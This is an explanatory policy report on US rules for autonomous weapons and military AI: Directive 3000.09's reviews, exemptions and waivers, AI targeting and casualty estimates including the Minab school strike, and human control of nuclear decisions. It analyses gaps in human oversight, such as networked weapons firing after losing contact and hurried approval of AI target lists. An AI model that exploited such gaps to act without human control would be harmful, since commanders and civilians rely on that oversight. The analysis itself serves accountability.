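- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous under the directive does not depend on whether it uses AI. Noah Tan's July 2026 Just Security article, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone. From the early 1990s, it could find and destroy enemy radars by itself, which arguably makes it autonomous under the directive. A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous, even though nobody steers it after launch.

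The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, control when it fires and guide itself to the target. If a drone found ten vehicles and displayed them on a screen, and the operator tapped three, the drone would still be semi-autonomous because a person chose the targets. The directive does not set a minimum time for looking at the screen, so the operator could be as hurried as the border analyst with fifty files a day.

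Tan roughly equates semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, and operator-supervised ones with a human on the loop. The match is inexact because the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on how the military intends to use it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop" who can intervene in a mission that the drone could complete alone. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to approve each attack. Two military units could therefore use the same drone, one as an autonomous weapon and the other as a semi-autonomous one.

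The directive has two safeguards against labeling a weapon semi-autonomous to avoid review. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for review. The combatant commanders, who run US military operations around the world, must also have senior approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that requires it. Neither safeguard settles whether a drone is autonomous if its software could select targets but its owners say they never intend to let it.

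### Appropriate levels of human judgment

US policy does not require a human in the loop for every strike, although it is commonly believed to. Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when force is used. It does not define "appropriate", and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it.

A commander can exercise this judgment before launch. In the first senior review, officials check that the design allows for human judgment in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon", which include decisions made well before a strike. A commander might, for example, send a drone to search a stretch of desert for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds. The commander chooses the place, time and type of target, but nobody approves the individual strikes. The directive allows this if the weapon has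 passed its reviews.

Even department officials have described the policy incorrectly. One told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". In fact, the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and attack targets without an operator. The official's statement may accurately describe how the armed forces operate, but outsiders cannot check that.

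Tan makes a smaller mistake in the same direction, writing that on a natural reading of the directive the military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. The directive contains no such rule. It requires senior approval for most offensive autonomous weapons but does not record whether any has received it. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 version, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots agreed with that reading but criticised the directive as "not a policy of self-restraint".

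The directive is deliberately vague about how much human judgment it requires. According to Tan, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the right level depends on the weapon's environment. This is reasonable for some weapons. A ship under attack from twenty missiles may have seconds to respond, and it could be sunk if a sailor had to approve every shot. But a standard that fits every situation is also hard to violate. If the department decides that choosing the patch of desert where a weapon operates is enough judgment, critics can cite nothing in the directive against it.

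The directive's more specific requirements cover some of what the standard leaves open. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Its controls must show operators what the system is doing and how to switch it off. The directive's third section requires weapons with AI to go through "rigorous" developmental and operational tests, which must confirm that staff can quickly reprogram the AI with new data. This contradicts NOTUS's report that the directive does not cover the testing of AI. These rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons.

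### The two senior reviews

An autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes needs approval from three senior officials before formal development. Before it is fielded (put into operational use), it needs a second approval from three senior officials, two of whom take part in both decisions.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
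| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | The equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests cover realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design keeps them unlikely and limits their consequences | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

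All three must agree, so any one of them can block a weapon. This is a stronger check than the framework placed on high-impact AI, where a single Chief AI Officer could waive the safeguards. None of the three runs the weapon programme under review. But they all hold senior posts in the same department, and no one outside it has a vote.

A working group supports the reviewers with lawyers, testers and specialists from across the department, and can advise a programme on whether it needs a review. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 directive had required reviews without explaining how to start one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the clearer procedure would make approval easier, since managers would know in advance what requirements they had to meet. The change therefore pleased people who worried about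 falling behind China but disappointed those who wanted fewer autonomous weapons.

The first review comes fairly late. Formal development of a major weapon begins at a stage called Milestone B, and Horowitz confirmed that the directive does not cover the laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments before it. Engineers may have spent years on a design by the time the three officials see it. It is harder to avoid the second review by calling a weapon an experiment, because the directive treats a prototype in operational use as fielded.

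An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside what the officials approved. A drone approved to attack radars in a desert would presumably need another review before attacking vehicles in a city. Software changes are harder to judge because they can be small and frequent. If a company retrains a drone's target-recognition model every two weeks, slight differences between versions may add up over a year to a large difference from the version the officials saw. The directive requires further testing after changes, but it does not specify how much accumulated change counts as a new weapon.

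### Weapons exempt from review

The directive exempts four classes of weapon from senior review.

| Exempt class | Example |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode intended for autonomous use | A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen |
| Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attack, and select only equipment as targets | A ship's guns in automatic mode against incoming missiles |
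| Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and select only equipment as targets | A gun on a robot boat that fires at attacking drones |
| Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment | A jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars |

Exempt weapons skip only the senior reviews. They must still meet the human judgment standard and go through testing and the department's usual approval process. The under secretary for acquisition must ensure that department rules require a written record of each finding that a weapon is exempt. The framework required no such record when an office decided that an AI tool was not high-impact.

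The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023 and could be very broad. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the exemption depended heavily on the word "defending". A robot carrying supplies through enemy territory may be attacked at any moment, so almost any weapon on it could count as defensive. Kallenborn also pointed out that the robot could fire on tanks, which usually have people inside. The exemption applies only if the weapon selects equipment rather than people, and a crewed tank appears to qualify as equipment.

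The exemption for defending bases and ships also expanded in 2023 to include "networked defense", in which the weapon is located away from the base it protects. The directive has no explicit rule for a broken connection. Breaking Defense concluded that such a weapon could keep firing if the network failed and its distant supervisor could no longer see it. The directive does not clearly allow this, because it requires that operators be able to intervene in an operator-supervised weapon, and they cannot do so after losing contact. But a designer could argue that they have this ability as long as the network normally works. A weapon that stops firing when it loses contact could leave a base undefended if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, while one that continues could fire in error, as Patriot air-defence batteries did in 2003.

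### A tank formation that scatters

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive defines it as a discrete group of potential targets, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Tan's article in Just Security describes a case that tests this definition. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The question is whether the swarm may then search for them one by one.

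Directive 3000.09 states that a general class of targets, or a type such as a particular model of tank, is not a specific target group. This is more explicit than Tan's inference from the directive's examples that a broad category such as "any armored vehicle" would probably not be specific enough. A swarm instructed to attack every tank of a particular model in a valley would therefore be selecting its own targets, so it would be an autonomous weapon and would need senior review.

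The directive does not settle whether the scattered tanks are still the group that the brigade selected. If there were twelve, the brigade's lawyer could argue that a person selected those twelve vehicles and that they remain the same vehicles wherever they drive. This argument works well if a reconnaissance drone has followed each tank without interruption, since the swarm can then limit its attack to those twelve.

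It works badly if the brigade has lost track of them. A tank moving at 30 km/h could be 10 km away after twenty minutes, so a search for all twelve might cover more than 300 square kilometres. If the swarm found a tank under some trees, it could not determine whether the tank was one of the twelve or belonged to another unit, only that it looked like the right sort of tank in roughly the right area. That is selection by type, which the directive rules out for a semi-autonomous weapon. Searching a smaller area would reduce the chance of a mistake, but the swarm still could not confirm that a tank was one of the twelve a person chose.

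One solution is to apply the rule about the commander's intentions. If the commander meant to destroy that formation and the swarm can no longer find it, the drones should ask an operator for new instructions. If jamming prevents this, they should break off the attack. But if the commander had instead ordered the destruction of "enemy armour in the valley", the swarm would be carrying out the order exactly. The attack is easier to complete under this broader order, but it is also harder to describe as semi-autonomous.

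The label matters because, if the army bought the swarm as a semi-autonomous weapon, no senior official had to check before the battle how well it distinguishes one scattered tank from another, or from a civilian lorry under a tarpaulin. Tan adds that if the swarm's attack violated the laws of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible. The department could remove much of the doubt by requiring either continuous tracking or a new decision by an operator once a group has dispersed.

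### Waivers and notice to Congress

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in "cases of urgent military need" if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries requests it. Human Rights Watch (2023) listed this waiver among the loopholes that the 2023 directive kept from the 2012 version.

The waiver lifts only the requirements for senior approval. The directive's separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgment still apply. But the waiver is looser in other ways than the framework's waivers for high-impact AI. The directive does not define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require a written risk assessment. A framework waiver had to be reported to the national security adviser within three days, while the directive did not require the deputy secretary to tell anyone outside the department about waiving both reviews of a lethal weapon.

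Congress has since closed part of this gap. *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, section 1061 of the 2026 NDAA, requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver. President Trump signed the act in December 2025, and the provision is now section 130g of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon or technology. It must be unclassified, but the secretary may put details in a classified annex.

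The duty applies to "any successor directive", so the department cannot escape it by reissuing the policy under a new number. But the department could avoid it by exempting a weapon from review, because only a waiver triggers the notice and an exempt weapon does not need one. If a new directive exempted armed drone swarms, for example, the department could field them without notifying Congress under section 130g. The committees also learn of a waiver only afterwards, when the weapon may already have been in use for a month. The section does not require the committees or the department to publish the notice.

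A provision of the 2025 NDAA already required reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and section 1061 extended those reports to cover legal reviews. Together the two laws should give Congress a reasonable idea of what the department has approved or rushed through, but the public has much less information.

In March 2019 a spokesperson stated that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that the department had waived the review for those that did. After the 2023 revision, officials stopped saying whether any weapon had been required to go through review. They repeatedly declined to discuss any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 one senior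 official said that the department had started the new process but that the details were "not unclassified". The public therefore does not know which weapons the reviewers have considered, or whether they have ever refused one.

### The update due in September 2026

The directive, more than a decade older than NSM-25, remained in place after the rescission of NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The update had to make sure that the department adopts AI deliberately and that its AI systems respect the chain of command. It also had to fit NSPM-11's general policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable. NSPM-11 does not mention appropriate levels of human judgment,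 so it did not require the department to keep or drop that standard.

As of 6 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there is no reliable public report that the department has issued an updated directive, so any changes are unknown. Tan described the update as pending on 24 July. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, also from July, dated the last revision to January 2023.

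The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a text without making it public. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has rules on official issuances that provide for a second website alongside the unclassified one (Department of War, 2026). NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, due on the same day as the update. A secret directive would break sharply with practice, since the department published the 2023 version and pointed to it as a sign of openness. Unless a secret replacement exists, the 2023 text still applies.

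Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, feared that speed would weaken the reviews. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent US weapons from attacking US troops, and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the ally would then close its bases to US forces. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June but had received none when he spoke to NOTUS about a week after sending the letter.

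Horowitz was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. That trust has some basis, because unreliable weapons endanger the soldiers near them. But reliability does not ensure human judgment. A drone that destroys every radar in its area without error is reliable, whether or not a person should have checked each one first. Horowitz thought Congress was the right place to guarantee the human role, and senators were trying to do that in the 2027 defence bill.

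The yearly reviews have a better justification than the 90-day deadline. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. The department reissued the 2012 directive only in 2023, and Horowitz attributed that timing to a bureaucratic rule that directives be renewed every ten years. Frequent revision would let the department deal with cases like the scattered tanks as they come up, but it would also give each new set of officials an early chance to widen the exemptions.

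### A new command and the reviewers

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The department wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The department plans to ask Congress for "service-like authorities", which would let the command acquire equipment much as the Army or Navy does.

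This could affect the reviews because the directive separates developing weapons from using them. The military services and a few other organisations develop weapons, test them and submit them for approval, and combatant commanders use them within the limits of that approval. A command with service-like powers would do both, so the people who wanted a weapon for an operation might also oversee its tests and decide whether it was exempt. Special Operations Command is a precedent, since the directive already lists it among the organisations that submit weapons.

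Under the 2023 text, the under secretaries and the vice chairman would still have to approve the new command's weapons. An updated directive could change that. The memo Vincent obtained sets dates for choosing a commander and for talks with Congress, and says Hegseth can delegate "available authorities" if Congress does not act. Vincent's account of the memo does not mention the senior reviews.

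## AI in targeting and casualty estimates

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* had one rule written specifically for conventional strikes. Before an agency could use AI to "determine collateral damage and casualty estimations" ahead of "kinetic action", meaning physical force such as bombs and missiles, it had to test the AI rigorously for "well-defined uses", and testing had to continue throughout the system's life. Trained staff who were responsible for the estimate also had to oversee it, using "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

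The rule extended to "identifying the presence of noncombatants", so it covered software that reports that a courtyard is empty, even if the software does not forecast casualties. It did not cover AI that counts the dead after a strike or proposes which building to hit. It also did not limit how many civilians a strike could harm.

The testing condition was fairly demanding. A model tested on drone video of open desert would presumably have needed new tests before anyone used it over a city, and again after it was retrained. But the rule did not set a pass mark or require the Defense Department to show the results to anyone outside the department.

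The oversight condition was vaguer because the framework did not define "judgment and care". NATO also uses this phrase in its principles for military AI, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. But the rule did assign oversight to the people responsible for the estimate, so having a lawyer review a sample of strikes a month later would not have been enough.

### How planners estimate civilian harm

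Older public versions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instructions describe a series of increasingly detailed checks. Planners can stop checking early if a check shows little risk to civilians. The table gives a simplified outline of the checks, with examples of where AI could be used and what the responsible person would need to see.

| Step | Where AI could enter | What the person would need |
|---|---|---|
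| Confirm that the target is military | Finding it in satellite images or drone video | Recent, dated images and a second source |
| Look for homes, schools and other civilian sites nearby | Classing buildings by their use | The age of the records, and how often the software mistakes flats for warehouses |
| Choose a weapon, angle and time that reduce the harm | Recommending a munition | The alternatives, and the harm expected from each |
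| Estimate casualties | Counting people on video or predicting how many are indoors | The assumptions and the likely error |
| Weigh the harm against the military advantage | Summarising the case for the commander | The evidence behind the summary, and enough time to reject it |

The casualty estimate is mostly multiplication. Suppose planners want to hit a weapons workshop beside a block of flats, and the blast would reach 800 square metres of the block. They assume one resident per 20 square metres at night and one per 80 by day, so the blast would reach 40 people at night or 10 by day. If they expect it to kill or badly injure a fifth of those people, the estimate is eight casualties at night and two by day, and they might schedule the strike for the morning.

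If image-recognition software wrongly labels the block a warehouse, with one person per 400 square metres, the same calculation gives 0.4 casualties at any hour. The arithmetic is correct, so an officer could catch the mistake only by checking the evidence about the building.

The framework's rule arguably covered the image software, whose label indicated to planners that almost nobody was there. It did not cover a spreadsheet that does the multiplication, because a spreadsheet is not AI.

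The casualty estimate also depends on planners having identified the target correctly. It forecasts harm to civilians in and around a military target, using what planners know about the place. If they have mistaken a school for a barracks, they will probably not count the pupils as civilians at risk.

### Software that is not a weapon

The rule mattered because Directive 3000.09 does not cover most software that only recommends targets. If a program shows a commander a ranked list of buildings and a pilot then drops an ordinary bomb on the first one, neither the program nor the bomb is likely to need senior review.

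The framework's list of high-impact activities did not mention targeting. A target-ranking program would probably still have met the general definition of a high-impact use. However, a Chief AI Officer could waive the safeguards for high-impact uses, but not the rule on casualty estimates.

In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose changing the definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover such software. They point out that the directive's test concerns what a system does, not what it is made of. Software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike could therefore meet the test as well as a drone could, and they expect it to operate soon without a human in the loop. They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select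 and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

Supporters of a broader definition in the directive also cite NSPM-11, which requires AI systems themselves to be controllable. They argue that if the definition covers only the drone, the software that makes the lethal decision escapes the testing and accountability that NSPM-11 is supposed to provide.

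Bondar and Mande want the US military to start experimenting with autonomy in its exercises now. They write that drones conduct roughly 80% of strike missions in Ukraine and that one small attack drone can occupy three to six people. They think only software can manage forces on that scale.

The main problem with their definition is that it would miss the software US forces use today, because a program that waits for a commander's approval does not engage targets without human intervention. If software and drones together could attack without an operator, the directive arguably already covers the combination, because its test is based on function.

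The paper also contains a broader version of the proposal, in which the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This would include target-ranking programs and perhaps also a program that sends ammunition lorries to the front. Three senior officials could hardly review all of these programs, let alone every software update.

Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, preferred to update the directive's definitions rather than overhaul them, but thought it unclear whether they could cover platforms that use AI in new ways. Another option is to leave the definitions alone and improve the testing. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends placing data and evaluation teams at the combatant commands, where staff develop and use AI that supports their decisions. These teams could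 keep up with frequent updates more easily than a committee in Washington, but they would work for the commanders who want the tools.

The casualty rule avoided this dispute by applying to a task. An agency that used AI to forecast civilian deaths had to test it, whether or not anyone considered the software a weapon. A similar rule for AI that nominates targets would have filled much of the gap that Bondar and Mande worry about.

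### Maven and the Iran war

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best-documented US targeting software. Most public information about its use in combat concerns 2026. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that the department started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video, which analysts at the time typically spent sixteen-hour days watching.

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the system did much more. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture. It identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested attack routes and munitions. Commanders could click on a screen to choose a target and a way to attack it. After a strike, the system could review damage reports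 and produce a new target list within minutes.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, became part of this arrangement in late 2024. Klare reports that commanders could use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them by importance. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The two accounts are compatible if other parts of the system turn those points into targets. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that US forces also used Claude in the January 2026 capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.

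None of these accounts describes Maven producing casualty estimates, but its munition suggestions are closely related to them because the size and type of a bomb largely determine how many bystanders it harms.

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of operations in Iran and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that several militaries have used AI in targeting for years, and suggests that the novelty in Iran was the scale and speed.

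These totals do not show how long anyone spent on each target. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, and many people can review targets at once. At ten minutes each, 340 targets would take about 57 hours of work, which is more than one reviewer could do in a day but manageable for eight. Whether the checks were adequate therefore depends on the number of reviewers and what they could see, which the department has not published.

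Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported. CNN also reported that the law holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, House Armed Services Committee chair Mike Rogers could not confirm that a person approved every strike, saying, "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it."

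Even if someone approved all 13,000 targets, approval alone may be a weak check. Witnesses made this point to Congress in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). An officer who sees only a recommended target and a button to approve it is in the same position as the border analyst who sees only a score.

There is little public evidence about Maven's accuracy. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has changed considerably since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy in Iran. They still show why the framework called for tests tied to particular uses, since an officer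 who relied on the 60% average would overestimate Maven's accuracy in bad weather.

On 9 March, ten days into the war, a Pentagon memo set out plans to make Maven a program of record, which would give it a permanent place in the budget. Bloomberg (2026) reported that, according to the memo, the change would enable "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) noted that every combatant command was already using Maven by then. The memo suggests that the department saw room to improve a system it was using to fight a war, though it does not prove that earlier testing was poor.

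### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent.

The strongest evidence about the cause comes from officials describing an unfinished inquiry. On 11 March, The New York Times reported that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The school had once been part of a military base, and US targeting data did not reflect the change. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that relying on such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

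It is unresolved whether AI contributed to the deadly school strike in Iran. Klare writes that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site was put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also calls AI's role unclear. Officials who spoke to The New York Times thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Central Command, which ran the operation, declined to comment on AI when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked.

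Investigators submitted their official findings to Central Command in April, but a US official told Egypt Independent that further review was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By early July, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings, according to the Associated Press (2026). Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. As of early December, no release is publicly known.

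The framework was still in force on the day of the strike. If software had reported that the building held no civilians, the Defense Department would have had to test that software and assign trained staff to oversee its reports. But if people had left an old military label in a database, the casualty rule would not have applied to the label, even if AI later put the building on a list.

*Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (Axios, July 2026) describes a House bill that would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI. This rule might not have helped at Minab, where that source may have been the outdated records. A recent photograph would have been a better check, and AI might have helped by comparing new satellite images with old target files and flagging buildings that had changed.

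### The offices that check for harm

The Defense Department used to have more people whose job was to catch such mistakes. In 2022 it formalised a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, with about 200 staff. They worked with commanders on target planning, helped compile "no-strike" lists that included schools and religious sites, and suggested smaller or more precise weapons, according to The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*. They could have helped the responsible person exercise the judgement and care the framework describes.

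Hegseth cut these teams by 90%, The Public's Radio reported. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* says that Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and that the department restored only a handful of posts during the Iran operations. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist and adviser to the programme, told ProPublica that what remained existed mostly on paper.

It is not known whether a full team would have saved the school. If the failures went back years, they probably began before the cuts, and the programme had not corrected them when fully staffed. But these teams could have checked old entries on target lists before a war, and the department lost most of that capacity shortly before its target list grew to thousands of entries.

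In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses whether major military systems work under realistic conditions, to cut its staff from 94 to 46. In his memo, he justified the cut as removing redundant and non-essential work. The armed services also test their own equipment, so targeting software may still be tested, but the cut leaves fewer testers who are independent of the organisations that buy and use it.

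### Casualty estimates after June 2026

The department was already expanding AI's role before the framework ended. In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting doctrine that allows greater use of AI in designating targets, according to a June Bloomberg report on internal documents, summarised by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Outsiders cannot check whether the new doctrine requires tests of AI casualty estimates.

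The framework's rule on AI casualty estimates lapsed with the rest of the framework on 5 June. No public rule specific to these estimates is known to have replaced it.

Planners presumably still estimate collateral damage, because the method comes from the military's own instructions and is older than NSM-25. The laws of war still require commanders to take feasible precautions and to call off attacks if they expect excessive civilian harm. But a commander is judged largely on the information available at the time, and the laws do not expressly require anyone to test the software that supplied that information. A commander who reasonably trusted a bad estimate might therefore have done nothing unlawful.

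NSPM-11's requirement that AI be controllable only partly fills this gap. Bondar and Mande describe controllability as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. For an AI casualty estimate, the outcome is the number of civilians the strike harms, so people could take corrective action only after they had used the estimate.

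## Keeping humans in nuclear weapons decisions

The last of the framework's nine prohibitions barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from any action "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Only the president can order a US nuclear strike, and nobody else has to agree. The clause therefore mattered most for the people who report an attack, prepare the president's options and carry out the order.

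### The commitment from 2022 to 2024

The wording came almost unchanged from the Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. In it, the department promised to maintain a human in the loop for these critical actions "in all cases". As Liang noted, the framework restated a position the Biden administration already held.

The framework turned the promise to maintain a human in the loop in nuclear weapons decisions into an order to agencies, but weakened it slightly by prohibiting only the use of AI "with the intent or purpose to" remove the human. An agency could therefore break the promise through neglect, for example by leaving a review post empty, without violating the framework's rule.

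The first version of the Political Declaration on military AI, from February 2023, asked other countries for a similar commitment to "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The final version, from November 2023, omitted this commitment. The framework required military users to follow the final version, so the framework would have had no rule on nuclear decisions without its own clause.

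On 16 November 2024, three weeks after the framework's release, Biden and Chinese president Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Liang describes this as a renewed commitment to the human-in-the-loop principle, but the statement was narrower than the framework's clause. It covered only the decision, not the warnings that lead to it or the orders that follow.

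Congress addressed the subject in the 2025 NDAA, which Biden signed in December 2024. In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, Congress gives its opinion that AI could help with early warning, communications and planning if the government takes particular care. It also declares it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and names three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

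The last safeguard applies to carrying out a decision. Section 1638 does not require a person to assess a warning or prepare the options. It also does not expressly require a person to make the decision, although it is written on the assumption that the president will.

Congress wrote the section about carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but descriptions often make it sound broader. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that it keeps human judgment over critical decisions such as the use of nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats it as the same policy that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima, although the two presidents spoke about making the decision.

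### What the framework's clause covered

The clause applied to both "informing" and "executing" a decision, so it covered more than any of the other texts except the 2022 review. The table lists the steps of a nuclear decision and the most plausible reading for each.

| Step | What AI could do | Did the clause require a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a launch | Spot a missile's heat in satellite data | Doubtful for the sensor itself |
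| Assessing the threat | Judge whether it is an attack, how large and aimed at what | Almost certainly |
| Planning options | Draft strike plans and forecast their effects | Probably for the options the president sees, less clearly for earlier work |
| Deciding | Recommend an option, or choose one | Yes for the choice, but AI could recommend |
| Issuing the order | Confirm that the order is genuine | Yes |
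| Transmitting it | Find a working communications link | Probably for sending the order, but not for finding the link |
| Launching | Fire the weapon | Yes |
| Stopping | Any of the above, for an order to end nuclear use | The same as for starting |

Most of the doubt comes from the word "critical", which could mean that an action is important or that the president cannot decide without it. The difference matters for attack warning because the United States uses both satellites and ground radars to check for an attack. If the military let AI assess the satellite data with no person involved, its lawyers could argue that this step was not critical because officers would still assess the radar data. If the military later automated the radar assessment too, the lawyers could argue that this step was not critical either, because the satellite data would still be assessed. The better reading is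 that the overall assessment was critical and needed a person, but the clause was not explicit about this.

The word "critical" also leaves unclear whether it covers work done long before a crisis. An AI system might maintain files on thousands of possible targets. If it labelled a civilian site as a command bunker, the mistake could appear years later in a strike option presented to the president. Updating one file hardly seems critical at the time, but the president's decision could depend on it.

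The word "remove" also limits the clause. Infrared satellites already detect the heat of a launch automatically, so new software at that step would not remove a person. The clause did not specify how many people had to stay. If AI replaced four members of a five-person team that assessed warnings, there would still be "a human" in the loop.

The requirement of intent created another gap. A command could buy software to speed up its assessments, leaving officers twenty seconds instead of three minutes to confirm each one. The officers would still be there but would have little chance of catching a mistake, and the ban would not apply because the command's purpose was speed.

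The clause also did not cover everyone who might advise the president, because NSM-25 exempted the president's office. The framework bound Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, but it would not have applied to a National Security Council aide who asked a chatbot to compare strike options during a crisis.

### How advice could shape the decision

Suppose that warning software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm for only one in 10,000 harmless events, such as fires and space launches. If it examines 1,000 harmless events a year, it will raise a false alarm about once every ten years. If the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand, the software will detect one about once every thousand years. An alarm is then about a hundred times more likely to be false than real.

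An attack would be much more likely in a severe crisis, but even if the chance were one in ten a year, only about half of alarms would be real. These figures are invented, and a real warning system would have other evidence to use. But they show why it would be misleading for the software to display "attack, 99% confidence", which an officer could easily take to mean that 99% of its alarms are real.

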